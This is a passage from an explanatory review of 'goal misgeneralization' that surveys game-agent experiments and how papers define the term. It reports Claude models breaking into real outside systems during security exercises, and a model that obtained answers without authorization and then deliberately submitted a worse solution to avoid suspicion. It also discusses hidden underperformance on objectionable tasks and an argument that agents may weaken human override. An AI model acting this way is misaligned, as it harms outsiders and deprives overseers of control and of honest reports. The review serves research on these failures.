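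The second possibility would be harder to fix than the failures in games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prevented misgeneralization in their mazes by training on levels where the proxy and the intended goal conflict. No such levels exist when the proxy is the grader's approval and the feedback is correct, because the grader always approves of the intended behaviour. A model that seeks approval then earns full reward however varied the training is. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training would be enough.

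### False beliefs and wrong priorities in the Claude incidents

The o3 experiment separates goals from beliefs because the researchers chose the model's beliefs. In real incidents, a model forms its own beliefs, which its goal may influence. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. It attributes them to "biased reasoning", meaning the models read evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to "recklessness", a willingness to risk harm for the sake of a task.

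In each exercise, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet. In July 2026, after the first three incidents came to light, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. Two months later it withdrew this explanation, writing that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

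If a false belief causes an action, correcting the belief should stop the action. Anthropic tested this on three incidents by editing the records at points shortly before or during the harmful steps, then letting the models continue from there many times.

| Model | What Anthropic added | What it measured | Without the addition | With the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | A statement in the model's own reasoning that the target is real | Stopping the attack | 5.5% | 100% |
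| Internal research model | A statement in the model's own reasoning that the internet is simulated | Stopping the attack | 5.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target is an established business | Acting against the target | 69% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access is not permitted | Acting against the target | 69% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A firmer note from the operator that access is prohibited | Acting against the target | 69% | 0% |
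| Claude Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet is real | Going outside the exercise | About 45% | About 45% |

The internal research model's case comes closest to a simple false belief. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, reached the wrong conclusion, and stopped after recognizing the name of a real company. In another test, Anthropic told the model it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun, it ended the exercise within four turns of finding that its assigned target had gone offline.

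Even so, the belief was not an innocent mistake. During the incident, the model took only 31% of the evidence as a sign of the real internet, but a separate copy of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece, took 66% of it that way.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but wrongly assumed it had permission, because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise. It answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorization. When asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that the authorization did not cover such a system. The model could therefore work out the right answer, but it raised the question of ownership or permission unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns.

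A false belief explains the Claude Mythos 5 case less well than the others. When copies of the model saw its evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to be from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. In reruns from a point just before the model committed to its plan, the stronger signs that the target was real raised the share that mentioned a possibly real target from about 11% to 88%, but did not significantly change the model's actions. Only a plain statement that the host was on the public internet made the model drop its original route in every rerun, and in 22% of those reruns it then looked for a simulated alternative.

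Mythos 5 would stop when it was certain that the system was real, but not when it thought this was only possible. This suggests a wrong priority, because the model gave too little weight to a risk it had mentioned itself. Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts with a tool that turns a model's internal activations into text. Of the 234 steps in which the model called its surroundings simulated, 44 contained a signal that they were real. Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive, and the tool's output can include false content.

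Another result points towards limited competence. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own work followed it. A model whose only goal was to finish the task should have ignored the reminder in both positions. Mythos 5 behaved much as a model would if it had difficulty following an instruction while it worked, which is at least partly a weakness of skill.

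A single failure may have more than one cause. The robot vacuum cleaner with the mirrored map had a faulty map, but its goal was fine. If a robot's map were wrong only in places where a correct map would make it stop sweeping, the pattern of errors would suggest that the robot's drive to sweep was producing them. Anthropic's comparison of evidence in and out of context suggests something similar for Mythos 5 and, less strongly, for the internal research model.

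Of the five conditions, *retained skill* is clearly met, since the models worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run. *Available competence* is also well supported. Stopping takes no special ability, the models could usually recognize the evidence when they saw it by itself, and better instructions, which count as tuning, often changed what they did.

The *attributable goal* needs careful wording. Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned task, so the models were pursuing the goal in their instructions, but without the limit of not harming outsiders. Similarly, InstructGPT may have learned to be informative without learning to decline harmful requests. In a properly isolated exercise, "find the hidden information" and "find it without harming outsiders" lead to the same behaviour because no outsiders are within reach. When the exercise is not isolated, the two goals lead to different behaviour.

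It is unclear whether the incidents meet the *correct feedback* condition. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no definitive cause. Examples occurred during reinforcement learning but did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the training did not directly reward them. If so, the incidents are plausible cases of goal misgeneralization, but if some training tasks rewarded results that models had obtained recklessly, specification gaming explains at least part of the behaviour.

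The incidents are also few, so Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of them, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Their 30% rate is hard to interpret because the action is reckless if the model was only guessing that it was in a test, but harmless if it had correctly recognized the test.

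### Low scores from a model that can do better

A low score attracts less suspicion than a break-in because it looks like a lack of ability. Højmark and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing. A model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might have looked suspicious. The score is poor evidence of the model's skill, since it had seen the answers and held back.

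A matched comparison would be more informative. For example, a developer could give a model the same coding tasks twice, changing only their stated purpose. The model might complete 30% of the tasks when they are described as work for a hospital and 20% when they are described as work for a tobacco company, without ever refusing or mentioning an objection.

Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness can be used to estimate the size of such an effect. If random work would complete none of the items and the model used its full ability for the hospital, its score for the tobacco company is 20/30, or about 0.67 out of 1. If it also held back for the hospital, the true score is lower. The model left 80% of the items unfinished for the tobacco company, but only 10 percentage points of that can be traced to the stated purpose. The other 70 may well be ordinary capability failure.

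For those 10 points, the comparison would establish *retained skill* and *available competence*, because the model did better when only the stated purpose changed. The goal would be less certain. One candidate is "avoid helping with work that seems wrong". To test it, researchers could ask the model how strongly it objects to each of a new set of tasks, then check whether those ratings predict where its work gets worse. If the model were only reacting to the word "tobacco", the pattern would be different.

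The developer might have wanted either a full effort or an open refusal, but would not have intended poor work presented as an honest attempt. Researchers would need the training records to check for *correct feedback*. If graders had accepted half-hearted work on tasks the model objected to, the model would only be doing what its training rewarded.

The example shows a weakness in the quick-tuning test for *available competence*. If the CoinRun agent did poorly after brief tuning, that would suggest it lacked the skill. But a language model might have the skill and not use it, and researchers would then record a capability failure when the fault was in the model's goal. A good result shows that the model has the skill, but a poor result shows that it lacks the skill only if researchers can also show that it was trying.

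## How papers and reports apply the term

Most people who write about goal misgeneralization define the term in a sentence or two, cite the 2022 papers and move on to their own subject without testing a system for it. Fifteen texts that define the term, eleven of them from 2025 and 2026, give an idea of how its meaning has shifted. A few were already known to discuss the term, and the rest came from four keyword searches of a preprint server, three of which covered only those two years. They are not a representative sample, and keyword searches miss texts that describe the same failure in other words, such as "shortcut learning".

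Ten of the fifteen definitions specify that the system keeps its skills in the new situation. None of the fifteen includes Shah and colleagues' requirement that the system could quickly learn to achieve the intended goal.

### Definitions that leave out competence

The wording can change even within one paper. In the abstract of *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) describe a maze agent that "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution". In the introduction, they leave out capabilities and write that the failure occurs when a model "acts to achieve an unintended goal, despite receiving accurate training feedback". Their formal definition includes capabilities again. By the introduction's wording alone, the label could apply to a robot vacuum cleaner that heads for the kitchen table, an unintended goal, and gets stuck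 against a chair before reaching it.

Google DeepMind's wording has changed. In 2022, Shah and colleagues wrote on the company's blog that the system "competently pursues the wrong goal". The company's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes an unintended goal that is consistent with the training data but leads to undesired outputs in new situations. Under the later wording, those outputs could be skilful or clumsy.

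The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the broadest definition, in which a model may "draw incorrect general lessons from its training data". The surrounding text discusses models acquiring goals that their developers did not intend and uses the CoinRun agent as its example, which mostly clarifies the intended meaning. But a policymaker who applied the definition by itself would count many ordinary errors as goal misgeneralization, such as a model having learned a wrong boiling point.

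Other texts loosen the condition of correct feedback. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, defines goal misgeneralization as achieving the intended objectives in training but pursuing a different one in deployment. It discusses the term together with specification gaming and warns that feedback may reward an answer for looking correct when the task is not done. Learning to produce such answers would be specification gaming. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* distinguishes the two failures but notes that they can occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes it badly. The designers would then have to correct the reward as well as vary the training.

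*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a practical reason for keeping competence in the definition. Suppose an agent plans with two learned components, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. If the agent fails because its predictions are poor, better predictions will help. But if its scores are biased towards the wrong outcome, better predictions will make it better at bringing about that outcome. An improvement that fixes a capability failure can therefore make goal misgeneralization worse, and a definition that covers both does not show this.

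In *AGI safety course workbook*, from a Google DeepMind course, Shah and Krakovna classify failures by whether the training data were incorrect and whether the system acts competently towards a goal. A failure is goal misgeneralization if the data were correct and the system acts competently towards a goal. It is a capability failure if the data were correct but the system does not act competently, and specification gaming if the data were incorrect and the system acts competently. The scheme has no name for an incompetent system with incorrect training data, although such a system is possible.

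*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' original definition formalizes goal-directedness but doesn't specify how little reward counts as low. Shah and colleagues' original definition sets no general reference value either, though two of their examples are partial exceptions. This gap matters for agents that often succeed partially or by accident, like the CoinRun agent.

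### Three agents and a doubtful skill

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis, applies the term "goal misgeneralization" to an agent in a small grid with lava. The agent's policy is a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that a person can read. The rules show that the agent had learned to keep an empty space on its left, which in this grid means following the wall, and not to step into lava. These two habits were enough to reach the goal in the one layout it trained on, but the agent had not learned how to get around lava.

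The thesis defines goal misgeneralization as learning robust skills but following unintended goals, and this agent has no obvious robust skill. It can't get around lava, so it lacks something the intended task needs. Its rule responds only to neighbouring squares, which is also close to what Orseau and colleagues treat as a device in their calculation. "Capability failure" seems the better label, unless following a wall counts as a non-trivial task. The readable policy is still an advantage, because the researcher could see what was wrong without inferring a goal from the agent's movements.

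Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, connects the term with a different fault, trusting targets that are impossible to reach. The agents in this thesis plan by imagining target states and then trying to reach them, and most trusted even the impossible ones. Zhao calls these impossible targets hallucinated and adds an evaluator that learns to reject them. Zhao holds that less hallucination "directly corresponds" to less goal misgeneralization, and that the evaluator also reduces capability misgeneralization.

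An agent that pursues an impossible target may still have the right final goal. Its mistake is about what it can reach, like that of the robot vacuum cleaner with the mirrored map. Zhao's glossary also describes the resulting actions as often erratic, which doesn't fit competent pursuit of a goal. The term "goal misgeneralization" would fit better if the agent steered efficiently towards a target that it could reach but that its designers didn't want. Because the evaluator is supposed to help with both failures, a higher score after adding it doesn't show which one the agent had.

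Nait El Barj and Sautory worked with the cheese maze, where earlier experiments make the label more plausible. They trained mice for 50 million steps with the cheese in or near the top right corner, then gave the language model GPT-4 a description of the set-up and 300 sample runs. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's output included the point that nothing in the training separated the cheese from its location. The researchers then had GPT-4 compare about 1,800 pairs of runs from mazes with the cheese in random places. They turned these comparisons into a new reward and trained the mice with it for the last 25 million steps in the original mazes.

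The resulting mice scored higher in the test mazes than mice trained throughout with the ordinary reward for seven of the ten sizes of training region, and about the same for the other three. The new reward did not help when the cheese was always in the same place.

Nait El Barj and Sautory measure capability by the reward in training and generalization by the reward in the test. The mice trained with their method always reached the maximum reward in training. However, neither measure distinguishes a mouse that walks purposefully to the corner of a test maze from one that gets lost in it. The mice did better after additional training, which gives some support to *available competence*. But that training made up a third of the total, and the researchers did not compare it with what a new network would need, so it is hard to call it quick tuning.

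### Describing, explaining and warning

In all these experiments, the term describes something an agent did. Other texts use it to explain why systems behave as they do or to warn about future systems. These claims are much broader, but the evidence for them comes from the same few agents.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on governing groups of AI agents, calls studies of goal misgeneralization the "most direct empirical evidence for spontaneous goal emergence". It lists the agents that ran past coins, ignored cheese, hoarded keys, felled trees and followed a bad guide, along with Gopher's redundant questions. It argues from these and other studies that capable models can acquire internal goals that diverge from what their developers specified.

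The 2022 papers claim less, since neither assumes that a system stores its goal internally. Researchers who looked inside the CoinRun and maze networks have not clearly found a single wrong goal. Pierucci and colleagues also write that the studies formalize the term by comparing agents with devices. Langosco and colleagues did, but applied the calculation only to scripted paths. "Spontaneous" is fair in that nobody rewarded the agents for the proxy goal as such, but the researchers deliberately put every coin at the right-hand end of the level so that a proxy would be available.

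Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, repeats the definition, including its clause about retained capabilities, and then uses goal misgeneralization in an argument about human control. Clark reasons that if a capable agent regards its goal as settled, people's power to override it lowers its chance of achieving that goal, which gives it a reason to weaken that power. Goal misgeneralization is one way an agent could acquire a goal that nobody intended. The game agents are evidence that this can happen, but not that an agent will then reason about being overridden, which the CoinRun agent never needed to do. Clark accepts that researchers disagree about how common settled goals are, and that nobody knows whether the most advanced models represent being shut down as undesirable.

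*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) is more cautious. According to the review, the examples conclusively show only "behavioral or functional" goal misgeneralization, in tests that differ greatly from training, so they provide no evidence about more realistic settings. It also notes that goal misgeneralization is often hard to distinguish from a capability failure, and that developers are unlikely to deploy a system with both problems. Goal misgeneralization is therefore more dangerous in a competent system, because people are more likely to notice and withdraw a system that plainly doesn't work. The review adds that if a capable enough system behaves as though it had the wrong goal, what is represented inside it may not matter. The break-ins by Claude models have since provided more realistic cases, although it is less certain that those models' training feedback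 was correct.

The table shows which of the five conditions each text states in its definition, and which it tests with measurements on a trained system. "Feedback" means correct feedback, "training" means training success, "skill" means retained skill, and "goal" means attributable goal. The table omits the fifth condition, available competence, because no definition states it and no text tests it directly.

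| Text | States | Tests | Main use of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* | Skill, goal | None | Explaining how unwanted goals could arise |
| *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* | Skill, goal | None | Weighing evidence of risk |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Skill, goal | Skill, goal | Describing agents' choices |
| Nait El Barj and Sautory | Feedback, training, skill, goal | Training | Testing a remedy |
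| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | Training, goal | None | Warning of risk |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Training, goal | None | Planning against risk |
| Pierucci and colleagues | Feedback, skill, goal | None | Explaining how unwanted goals arise |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Goal, from the context | None | Informing policymakers about risk |
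| *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* | Training, skill, goal | Training | Describing one agent |
| Brown and Young | Skill, goal | Goal | Predicting agents' choices |
| Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* | Training, goal | None | Disputing an argument about risk |
| Friedl and colleagues | Training, skill, goal | None | Proving a limit of training |
| *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* | Skill, goal | None | Grouping related research |
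| Clark | Skill, goal | None | Supporting an argument about risk |
| *Trustworthy Agentic AI* | Training, goal | None | Surveying how agents fail |

Four of the fifteen texts report a relevant measurement, and only Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured skill in the new situation separately from preference. Readers would not expect a proof or a report for policymakers to include such measurements. But several of these texts rely on the same few agents from the 2022 papers, so the number of papers that mention goal misgeneralization is a poor guide to the number of known cases.

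### Is "misgeneralization" the right word?

Some researchers object to the term itself. On an online forum in 2023, one critic imagined an AI that behaves in training as if it wants to make people happy. It might be pursuing a concept of happiness that matches ours in ordinary cases but, once the AI is powerful, also covers people kept in isolation and dosed with opioids. Or it might never have pursued happiness, only a mixture of other drives that happened to make people happy in training, until new circumstances upset the balance.

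The critic complained that *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* put the opioid AI and the AI with mixed drives under one heading, although their problems need different repairs. Designers would have to make the opioid AI's concept of happiness match theirs in extreme cases, but get the other AI to care about one particular thing in the first place. The critic thought "misgeneralization" was misleading for the opioid AI and even worse for the other. When primates became clever enough to invent condoms, they didn't misgeneralize a concept of genetic fitness, because they had never had that concept or aimed at it.

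The critic worried that, in practice, a single label makes the problems easier to dismiss, because people might assume that a smarter AI will know what we mean by happiness. The critic agreed that it probably will, but answered that knowing what people mean is different from caring about it.

Thorstad, who disputes arguments that AI will seek power, has since reasoned much like the people the critic had in mind. He argues that misgeneralization becomes rarer and milder as systems grow more capable and meet more varied situations. As support, he notes that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. He put the idea to GPT-4o, which rejected it. GPT-4o's answer shows that it knows this would be a mistake, but doesn't settle the disagreement, which is about how models act. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.7 acknowledged that its authorization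 did not cover a real company's system, but it had already broken into one.

Thorstad's stronger objection is that no known example comes close to the degree of misgeneralization a catastrophe would require, and that many involve very simple systems. The Claude incidents involved far more capable systems than the game agents, but they too fell far short of the permanent loss of human control he discusses.

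Several people defended the word "goal" in reply to the forum post. One argued that it refers only to a behavioural goal, which is a goal that an observer ascribes to a system to predict what it does. "Get the coin" predicts the CoinRun agent's behaviour well in training, but not after the coin moves. On this view, using the term implies nothing about what the agent wanted. This agrees with both 2022 definitions, although it implies that the observer's description is the thing that fails to generalize. It also doesn't support using the label as evidence of goals inside a network.

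Another defender compared the word to a programmer saying that her software "behaved incorrectly", meaning that it did not follow her plan. A commenter objected that "misgeneralization" suggests there is one natural, correct way to generalize. The commenter preferred "malgeneralization", which would mean only that somebody disliked the result, but admitted that people might take it as short for "malicious generalization".

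One of Langosco's co-authors classified the cases differently, on the grounds that goal misgeneralization requires a system to do badly on its training objective. An AI rewarded for making people happy does well on that objective if it makes them happy with drugs, so the co-author classed the opioid AI as a case of a badly specified reward. The co-author counted only the AI with mixed drives as goal misgeneralization, though the critic had thought the term fitted that AI worst.

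The same co-author quoted the group's published definition and called it flawed in many ways. One objection was that a game's reward is defined over the states of the game, but an agent's goal might concern things outside it. The co-author also questioned applying a reward function to situations beyond those in training, but knew of no definition without similarly serious flaws.

The opioid example has the same flaw, because whether the drugged people count as happy depends on how someone extends the reward to a situation that never occurred in training. If human raters would have given the drugging a low score, the AI does badly on the training objective after all, and the case could be goal misgeneralization. The maze with the red line and the yellow gem raised the same difficulty on a small scale.

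Another commenter doubted that the critic's distinction was useful, arguing that having one wrong goal differs only in degree from having a thousand small wrong ones. But the distinction matters when checking for an *attributable goal*, because an AI with mixed drives might resemble the maze network trained with cheese in a 5 by 5 region. That network's choices are fairly predictable but hard to describe as pursuing one goal.

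### How much searching the examples took

Published examples can show that goal misgeneralization happens, but they are poor evidence of how often it does. After the DeepMind team described its cases in the online post *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a reader asked whether the results had taken much "coaxing". Rohin Shah answered from memory and warned that some details were probably wrong. He said that InstructGPT and the agent that followed a bad guide had taken none, because the team found both cases "in the wild", and that the idea for Gopher's redundant questions had worked immediately.

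The game with monsters and shields needed a lot of adjustment. The team knew from the start which failure it wanted to produce. In one early version, the agent learned to run away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the team made the monsters faster. In another, the agent seemed to wander almost at random. Shah thought the apples and shields might have been so close together that planning a route brought little benefit.

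The tree game began as a version of the monster game for an agent that never stops learning. The team spent a long time looking for an algorithm that worked, but the agent typically didn't even learn to collect shields. It learned once the team removed the shields and kept only the trees.

Other ideas did not make it into the paper. The team suspected that a language model summarizing news articles might learn that stating real-world facts is important, and then make up facts when it summarized essays that contained none. Shah recalled that the model did sometimes make up facts, but the overall impression was that "it does weird stuff", not that it competently pursued a goal.

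Despite these adjustments, the examples demonstrate that goal misgeneralization is possible. A researcher may build the conditions for a failure to show that it can happen, and the team needed competent agents to show this one. But the team set aside versions in which the agent was incompetent or its behaviour fitted no simple goal, so readers can't tell from the published cases how often a distribution shift leads to goal misgeneralization and how often to a capability failure. The public spreadsheet in which Shah and colleagues collect examples from other researchers has the same limit, because they ask only for cases of goal misgeneralization.

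Shah and colleagues label some CoinRun videos "cherry-picked" on their paper's web page and link to randomly selected ones, so viewers can check whether the chosen runs are typical.

One reader concluded from Shah's answer that systems in strange situations can stay surprisingly competent, but usually don't. Shah agreed that this was true of systems at the time, but expected it to change as systems became more general. Later evidence is mixed. The Claude models worked skilfully for many hours during the break-ins, but Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less coherent the longer they reasoned or acted.

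Another reader thought the examples were capability failures. This reader argued that an agent will naturally fail if it can't keep learning after its environment changes, and that the tree agent, which could keep learning, did eventually achieve the intended goal. The argument about learning is too broad, because it implies that every failure of a fixed policy is a capability failure, including that of a robot vacuum cleaner that skilfully sweeps the wrong part of the floor. The objection is more reasonable for the tree agent, which may not have been competent before the collapse.

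### Failures without a separate test

The tree agent also shows why the DeepMind team doesn't consider a split between training and testing essential, since any moment can count as the test. Continual learning lets a system learn from each mistake, but *more examples of goal misgeneralization* points out that a single action may put the system beyond further correction, for instance if it copies itself to a server where it can't be trained. Similarly, in the version of the tree game where trees can't grow back, later learning can't undo felling the last one.

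This lets researchers apply the definition to systems that developers keep updating, but they must then judge what counts as a "new situation". If every moment can be a test, a learner's first mistake at any task could count as a failure under distribution shift. The tree game has an identifiable change, from plentiful trees to scarce ones. A researcher would need to identify a comparable change for a language model in daily use before applying the label.

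The team also expects *correct feedback* to become harder to check as systems become more complicated, because it will be harder to collect the rewards the systems actually received and to work out how raters would have scored a response they never saw. This problem already arose with InstructGPT. The course workbook includes a similar question, in which the model explains how to break into a neighbour's house and students can choose "it depends" as an answer.
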